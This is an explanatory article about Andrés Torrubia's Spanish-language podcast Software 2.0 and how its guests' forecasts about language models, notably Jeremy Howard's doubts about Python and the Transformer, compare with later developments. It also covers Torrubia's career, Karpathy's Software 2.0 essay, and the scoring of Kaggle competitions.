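# Andrés Torrubia and the Software 2.0 podcast: what it said about progress in language models

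## Who is Andrés Torrubia, and what is the Software 2.0 podcast?

*Software 2.0* is a Spanish-language interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Its host is Andrés Torrubia, a Spanish entrepreneur who has won a machine-learning competition. The podcast began in 2019 or 2020 and ran for 49 episodes. The last episodes came out after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In the show's own description, reproduced in the podcast directory entry Rephonic's *Software 2.0*, Torrubia called AI a transforming tool and said there was too little material about it in Spanish. Torrubia planned to interview important people in the field every week, in Spanish, so that listeners could hear what the "giants" of AI think and perhaps take some inspiration from it. Because of this format, the podcast mostly records other people's views, which limits its use as a record of Torrubia's own opinions.

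The podcast was meant to be weekly but seems to have come out closer to monthly. In April 2026 Rephonic gave its age as six years, which puts its start in 2019 or 2020. The last episode is a conversation with gold medallists from a contest on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions and scores entries on data the entrants can't see. That contest closed at the end of January 2023, so the episode is from February 2023 at the earliest. If it came out soon after the contest, the show released 49 episodes in roughly three years, or a little more than one a month, and Rephonic classes it as monthly. The count was 49 in both October 2025 and April 2026, so the podcast looks dormant, though shows often go quiet without the host announcing an end.

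The podcast's guests were not all researchers. They included Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai; Elen Irazabal, a lawyer and programmer who discussed how AI relates to law and regulation; and Carlos Muñoz, who handles legal matters at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In at least one episode, the one on ChatGPT, Torrubia answered listeners' questions from Twitter instead of interviewing a guest.

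Torrubia seems to have presented the show alone. The podcast directory Rephonic credits only him, whereas it credits both Antonio Ortiz and Matías S. Zavia for *monos estocásticos*, a Spanish podcast with an overlapping audience. A directory entry would probably omit a guest presenter who stood in for an episode or two, but it would be unlikely to omit a regular co-host.

### Torrubia's career

Torrubia ran software companies before he came to AI. In 1999 he and a cousin, Alex Torrubia, founded Trymedia Systems in Spain, and after raising money in New York they moved it to San Francisco. Trymedia sold PC games as downloads when most games still came on discs. Its ActiveMARK products combined copy protection with payment and sales reporting, so that a publisher could put a game online and still charge for it. *Macrovision to Acquire Trymedia*, a 2005 trade-press report in Game Developer, put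 the sale price at $34 million in cash and repeated the company's claim to run the world's largest distribution network of its kind.

Torrubia's next company was Fixr.com, a website where American homeowners can look up what a new roof or kitchen refit should cost and find contractors. *Andres Torrubia*, a short biography from the Spanish bank foundation Fundación Bankinter, lists Torrubia as Fixr.com's co-founder and chief executive. It also lists ten US patents on cybersecurity and compression, and an Eisenhower Fellowship, an American exchange programme for people in mid-career.

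Torrubia's title of chief executive of Fixr.com is out of date. The biography is undated, but the latest success it lists is a competition in December 2018, so it was probably written in 2019. SolarReviews (2022), an American consumer site for home solar power, announced on 5 July 2022 that it had bought Fixr.com and its Spanish subsidiary. *Fixr.com Rebrands* (Graham, 2023), a press release from Fixr.com, dates the purchase to 2021, though the difference may just be a delay between the deal and the announcement. The press release names Andy Sendy as the company's president. In May 2026, Fixr.com's *Our Team* page listed staff from the chief operating officer to the editing assistants but not Torrubia, whose current occupation is unclear.

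None of these companies built language models. Torrubia has shipped software to paying customers for two decades, at Trymedia and Fixr.com, so he has a reasonable background for judging whether a new tool is useful. The competition is the evidence that he has direct experience of training neural networks.

### The 2018 lidar competition

According to Fundación Bankinter's short biography of him, Torrubia won a self-driving car contest held by the Chinese technology company Alibaba in December 2018, in which the task was to label laser scans. The biography is the only source for the win. Short biographies usually rely on information from their subjects, so the claim deserves a little caution, but it is specific and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

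A self-driving car carries a lidar, a device that sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. Each returning pulse gives the position of one point on a surface, and a full sweep gives the coordinates of many thousands of points around the car, called a cloud. Segmentation labels each point, for example as "car", "cyclist" or "road", so that the driving software can distinguish points it may drive over from those it must avoid.

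This is harder than labelling a photograph, because pixels sit on a regular grid, while lidar points are sparse and irregular, and thin out with distance from the car. A pedestrian may return hundreds of points at five metres but only a handful at fifty. Wu and Yang (2020), in *Ground-distance segmentation of 3D LiDAR point cloud toward autonomous driving*, tackled the problem for city streets by giving the model extra information about the ground surface. People, cars and lamp posts all stand on the ground, so knowing where the ground is helps the model distinguish them from it.

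Alibaba's own rules may have differed in detail, but Waymo's *3D Semantic Segmentation*, the rules of a comparable contest from an American self-driving company, show how the scoring of such a task works. For each class of object the organisers compute the "intersection over union":

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the points the model correctly gives that label, false positives (FP) are the points it wrongly gives that label, and false negatives (FN) are the points of that class it misses. Suppose a scan contains 100 pedestrian points, and a model labels 90 points as pedestrian, 60 of them correctly. Then TP is 60, FP is 30 and FN is 40, so the score is 60/130, or about 0.46. The final score is the average over all the classes.

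Plain accuracy would be a bad substitute for average intersection over union. In a scan of 100,000 points with only 100 on pedestrians, a model that never detects a pedestrian can still be 99.9% accurate. Its intersection over union for pedestrians is zero, which lowers the average as much as a zero for the road surface would, because every class counts equally.

Waymo also lets each entrant submit against the test data only three times in 30 days. Without a limit, an entrant could submit hundreds of slightly different models and keep whichever scored best by chance. A win in such a contest is therefore decent evidence of skill at getting a neural network to work on new data. But that skill is in perception, and a person can be very good at labelling laser scans without special insight into how language models will develop.

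### What "Software 2.0" means

The podcast shares its title with a well-known essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, dated November 2017 on his website. The phrase got its usual meaning from that essay, but the shared title alone does not prove that Torrubia borrowed it. Karpathy also spoke on the subject at a Full Stack Deep Learning course. *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), from that course, introduces him as Tesla's senior director of AI and a former research scientist at OpenAI.

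*Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017) divided programs into two kinds. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, usually as a set of examples with the right answers attached, and chooses the rough structure of a neural network. The computer then searches for numbers, called weights or parameters, that make the network meet the goal. These weights are the program. Nobody writes them by hand, since even in 2017 a typical network had millions.

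To recognise pedestrians in a laser scan, for example, a programmer working in the older way might write a rule that labels a cluster of points "pedestrian" if it stands on the ground, is between 1 and 2 metres tall and is less than 80 centimetres wide. The rule is easy to read, but it makes mistakes. It would label a post box as a pedestrian, and it would miss a toddler, who is too short, and a parent with a pram, who is too wide. The programmer can add an exception for each case, but the exceptions soon conflict with each other.

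For the learned version, people first label a large number of scans by hand. The network starts with random weights, so its first guesses are worthless. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the guesses are from the correct labels, and the training procedure works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step that way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

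Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. After enough repetitions the network separates pedestrians from post boxes, although no line in it defines either. If it still confuses the two, the developer adds more labelled examples of the hard case and trains it again, as Karpathy described, instead of writing an exception. Most of the work of programming therefore becomes collecting and cleaning data.

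Karpathy thought the change would reach any problem where people can easily and repeatedly check a result but would struggle to write down the method. His examples were image recognition, speech, translation, the game of Go, and a database experiment in which a neural network replaced a standard indexing method and ran up to 70% faster. He also complained that people treated neural networks as just another tool, sometimes useful for winning Kaggle competitions, and so missed a change in how people make software.

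Karpathy acknowledged the drawbacks. A trained network may work very well without anyone understanding how, and he predicted that developers would often have to choose between a model that is 90% accurate and understandable and one that is 99% accurate and opaque. The hand-written pedestrian rule is less accurate, but anyone can see why it misclassified the post box. A network can also fail silently, for instance by absorbing a bias from its training data.

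### From learned programs to language models

Translation is the closest of the essay's examples to a language model. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same weights also let it answer questions and write prose and computer code. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on such a model. In Karpathy's terms, the model is Software 2.0, and a large share of the public internet serves as its training examples.

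Karpathy, who coined the term "Software 2.0", later called large language models "Software 3.0" because their users program them in English, and the written request replaces the source code. *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (Trencseni, 2025) summarises the talk in which he made this argument.

ChatGPT first ran on GPT-3.5, and in March 2023 OpenAI added a stronger model, GPT-4, to the same chatbot. Both models use the Transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, a few months before Karpathy's essay. Its main component, attention, lets the network weigh every earlier word when it predicts the next one. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", the network has to use "keys", although "cabinet" is closer.

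Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters. Karpathy had already listed this as an attraction of neural networks, because a developer who gets more data or computing power can enlarge the network, train it again and expect a better program, which is seldom true of hand-written code. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, around the time the podcast began, has 175 billion parameters. Three years earlier, Karpathy had thought millions were typical. Throughout the podcast's run, a central disagreement about AI was how much further scaling would improve the technology.

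That disagreement also involves frontier models, which are the most capable AI models available at a given time, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The lidar contest was a benchmark with a prize. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley et al., 2019), which presents a public benchmark for the same labelling task, credits benchmarks and datasets with driving the whole progress of computer vision and calls large datasets a crucial prerequisite for the arrival of deep learning. Prior exposure to the test is a bigger problem for language models than for lidar models, because a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the questions and answers, and can then score well on problems it could not otherwise have solved.

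## What was said about the progress of language models, on the podcast and after it?

The earliest forecast on record from *Software 2.0* came from a guest, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, in 2020. According to the episode description, the future of deep learning might lie outside both Python, the programming language most researchers use, and the Transformer. The description gives no reasons or timeline, and it doesn't indicate whether Torrubia agreed.

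Howard made the Python half of the argument that same year in a separate interview, Weights & Biases' *Jeremy Howard*. The interviewer was Lukas Biewald, who hosts the podcast of Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. This interview has a full but rough transcript, which puts the start of the answer about Python under Biewald's name, though the answer is clearly Howard's. Howard did not discuss the future of Transformers in the interview.

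### Howard's case against Python

"Python is not the future of machine learning," Howard told Biewald. "It can't be." He liked how easily a programmer can change the way Python itself works, and fast.ai's software relied on this heavily. His main complaint was speed. Code that needed to run fast had to call something written in another language, usually C, and running tasks in parallel meant starting a separate process for each.

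Suppose a program has to add two lists of a million numbers. In an ordinary loop, Python does one addition at a time and checks what kind of objects it is adding before each one. A compiled language determines this once, before the program runs, and can finish many times faster. Machine-learning libraries avoid the slowdown by supplying ready-made operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, which specialists have written in a faster language. The researcher's Python code only starts these operations.

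The arrangement works until a researcher wants an operation that nobody has written yet. Howard said that with Keras, a popular library at the time, this often meant writing the new piece in C++. Many researchers can't do that, or won't for an idea that will probably fail. A slow language can therefore hold back research as well as programs, because people tend to test ideas that are easy to try with their tools.

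Howard's preferred replacement was Julia, a compiled language in which a programmer can write everything, including the small programs that run on a graphics chip. Julia also chooses the right version of a function based on the types of data passed to it. Howard's example was "rotate", which means the same thing for a photograph, a 3D medical scan, a point cloud and a set of markers on a human body, but needs a different calculation for each. Julia has this feature built in, while fast.ai had to write its own version for Python.

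Howard was confident about Python's weaknesses but had no firm prediction about what would replace it. He was less sure that Julia would win, since it had little corporate support and he couldn't see how the company behind it would make money once investors stopped funding it. He had also explored Swift with its inventor, Chris Lattner, but Lattner had since left Google.

Five years later, in 2025, Python was still the main language of machine learning and Julia a minority choice. Howard had identified real problems, but he underestimated how much work people would do to keep a language they already knew. Developers had fixed several of the problems without leaving Python. In 2021 OpenAI released Triton, which lets people write programs for graphics chips in Python-like code. PyTorch, the most widely used library, gained a compiler in 2023 that makes ordinary model code run faster. Python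 3.14, released in October 2025, officially supports a version of the language that can run several threads of Python code at once.

### Howard, GPT and the Transformer

Howard was unusually well qualified to comment on language models, since he had helped work out how to train them. He told Weights & Biases that when he moved into language research, he was shocked to find that nobody he spoke to there knew the previous three or four years of work on images. Image researchers routinely used transfer learning, training a network on one large task and reusing its weights for another. Howard asked language researchers about doing this on a huge scale with language models. They told him it was a stupid idea, while image researchers assumed that everybody was already doing it.

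The result was ULMFiT, a method that Howard published with Sebastian Ruder in 2018. A network first learns to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, then does the same with the kind of text it will have to handle, such as film reviews. Finally, it learns from labelled examples to sort good reviews from bad ones. It needs far fewer labels because it has already learned a lot of English by then. In one of Howard and Ruder's tests, a network trained this way with 100 labelled examples did as well as one trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

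Howard said that ULMFiT led to GPT, and GPT to GPT-2. He has an obvious interest in that account, but it is fair. When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT in 2018, they named ULMFiT among the closest earlier work, and they kept its basic approach of general training followed by specific training. They replaced ULMFiT's recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read, with a Transformer. They did so partly because a Transformer better handles connections between words that are far apart.

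The usual technical argument against Transformers in 2020 was the amount of computation they needed for long texts, though it is unknown whether Howard made this argument on Torrubia's podcast. Standard attention compares the words of a text with one another, so the number of comparisons grows roughly as the square of the number of words. A text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons, and one of 10,000 words needs about 100 million, a hundred times as many. A recurrent network needs only ten times the computation for ten times the text, and many researchers were looking for a design that would keep this advantage without losing the Transformer's accuracy.

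No such design had replaced the Transformer by 2025. Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as Transformers, and the strongest models with published designs, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were Transformers too. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a language model that uses a substitute for standard attention that needs less computation in three quarters of its layers, and standard attention in the rest. If such hybrids replace standard Transformers, the 2020 forecast will look partly right. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it was worded as "may not" and had no date, but anyone who avoided Transformers because of it in 2020 would have missed the next five years of progress.

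### Other forecasts in the Weights & Biases interview

Howard also talked about how quickly the field was changing. fast.ai was producing two new courses a year because the old ones went out of date. He warned students that the details they were learning would be useless within a year or two, although the concepts would last. As evidence he listed the software libraries the course had already used, ending with PyTorch. His evidence was about tools, which then settled down. PyTorch was still the standard library in 2025, while language models changed much faster than the software used to build them.

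Howard's larger ambition was to let people use deep learning without writing any code. He regarded the 140 or so hours of teaching in the fast.ai course as a failure, because good enough software would make the course unnecessary, and he hoped to remove the need for code over the following couple of years. ChatGPT arrived about two years later and let anyone use deep learning by typing a sentence. But Howard had pictured a doctor or a biologist training a model on their own data, whereas ChatGPT's users all share one general model that OpenAI trained.

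Howard also said that an algorithm learns only from the data it receives and generally can't extrapolate to patterns it has not yet seen. He thought every user should understand this limit, whether or not they write code. The advice was sound for someone training an image classifier but a poor guide to what large language models went on to do. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new. People can argue about whether the systems extrapolated or cleverly combined familiar steps, but few readers of Howard's rule in 2020 would have predicted the result.

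### Torrubia's own research

Torrubia is listed as an author of two machine-learning papers from these years. CSAuthors, a database of computer-science authors, lists at least six papers under the name Andres Torrubia between 1999 and 2021. All appear to be by the same person, since the older ones are about cryptography and digital rights management, which was Trymedia's business.

*A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space to find NMR property prediction models* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition in which some 2,700 teams tried to predict magnetic properties of molecules, which chemists otherwise calculate slowly with quantum mechanics. The strongest entries made the Transformer look promising for this kind of problem. Torrubia co-authored the paper in the same year that a guest on his show doubted the Transformer's future. But the paper is about chemistry and has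 many authors, so it is weak evidence of what Torrubia expected from chatbots.

*XDEEP-MSI* (2021) is less closely related to language models. It presents a system for detecting a genetic feature of bowel cancer, and emphasizes explaining the system's results and resisting bias. Karpathy had warned that learned programs were weak in both respects.

### The ChatGPT episode

Torrubia was the speaker in the ChatGPT episode, but only a one-sentence description of it is openly available. That description, on Rephonic, doesn't include his impressions or his answers to listeners. Rephonic advertises full transcripts of the show, so a transcript of this episode may exist.

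The date of the episode affects which model those impressions could be about. Most podcasters recorded their reactions within weeks of ChatGPT's release. If Torrubia did too, he was judging GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 came out more than three months later. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam and GPT-4 around the top tenth. A later reanalysis ranked GPT-4 a good deal lower, but still far ahead of GPT-3.5. Someone who found ChatGPT unreliable in December 2022 could easily have had a higher opinion of it by April 2023.

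### Licences and a shopping contest

The next guest, Carlos Muñoz of Hugging Face, talked about OpenRAIL licences (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence") and how they apply to models, parameters, data and code. Again, only a description of the episode is available. An OpenRAIL licence lets anyone use, modify and sell a model without paying, but it forbids a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions. For example, the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, forbids using the model to exploit children or give medical advice.

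Ordinary open-source licences were written for source code and don't restrict what people do with a program. The developer of a neural network may want to publish the code freely but attach conditions to the weights. Those conditions work only if they are enforced, and a licence can't physically stop someone who has downloaded the weights from running the model for a forbidden purpose. The owner may never find out. Licensing affects who can use language models, but it has little bearing on how fast they improve.

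The last episode listed is the conversation with Virilo Tejedor, Enric Rovira and a third teammate, who explained how they won a gold medal in Kaggle's OTTO competition. (Gold on Kaggle goes to a small group of top teams, so it does not have to mean first place.) OTTO is a German online shop. It gave entrants about 12 million anonymous shopping sessions and asked them to predict what shoppers in another set would click on, put in the basket and order. For each of these an entrant could name up to 20 products. The organisers worked out what share of the real products the guesses had caught, known as recall or R, and combined the results:

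Score = 0.10 × R(clicks) + 0.30 × R(baskets) + 0.60 × R(orders)

An entry that correctly predicted 50% of clicks, 40% of basket additions and 65% of orders would score 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.39, or 0.56. Orders count most because they bring in the money.

A Kaggle score is good evidence that a model works on its particular task. During a contest, Kaggle shows entrants their results on one part of the hidden data, then uses the rest to decide the final ranking. A team that has tuned its model to the first part usually drops when the final results appear.

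The OTTO competition is poor evidence of general progress in AI. The teams had three months to build something for OTTO's shoppers, and the finished models could do nothing else. Many of the strong entries counted which products people looked at together, then ranked the candidates with decision trees, a much older technique than the Transformer. A higher score might show only that the team worked harder. Language models may have seen a benchmark's questions in training, but benchmarks can test one model on dozens of subjects it wasn't specially built for. Steadily rising scores across many benchmarks, including new ones, are much better evidence of general progress.

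### After GPT-4

Neither of the two episodes listed after the ChatGPT one is about a new model, so the show has no episode devoted to GPT-4 or any later system. Outside the podcast, Torrubia explains the development, potential and future of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) in an episode of Fundación Bankinter's series Innoverse. The foundation's web page for it is undated, but it calls generative AI one of the technologies with the greatest impact at the moment, which suggests 2023 or later, when the term was in everyday use.

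The word "future" in that summary is the closest thing to a sign that Torrubia made public forecasts about these systems. But the page has only a one-sentence summary and no transcript, and the remark about impact is Fundación Bankinter's. The foundation's biography of him, probably written in 2019, before GPT-3, calls him a "big believer in the transformative power of machine learning", but that is also the foundation's wording and gives no timescale. There seems to be no published quotation from Torrubia about GPT-4, later models, scaling or benchmark scores.
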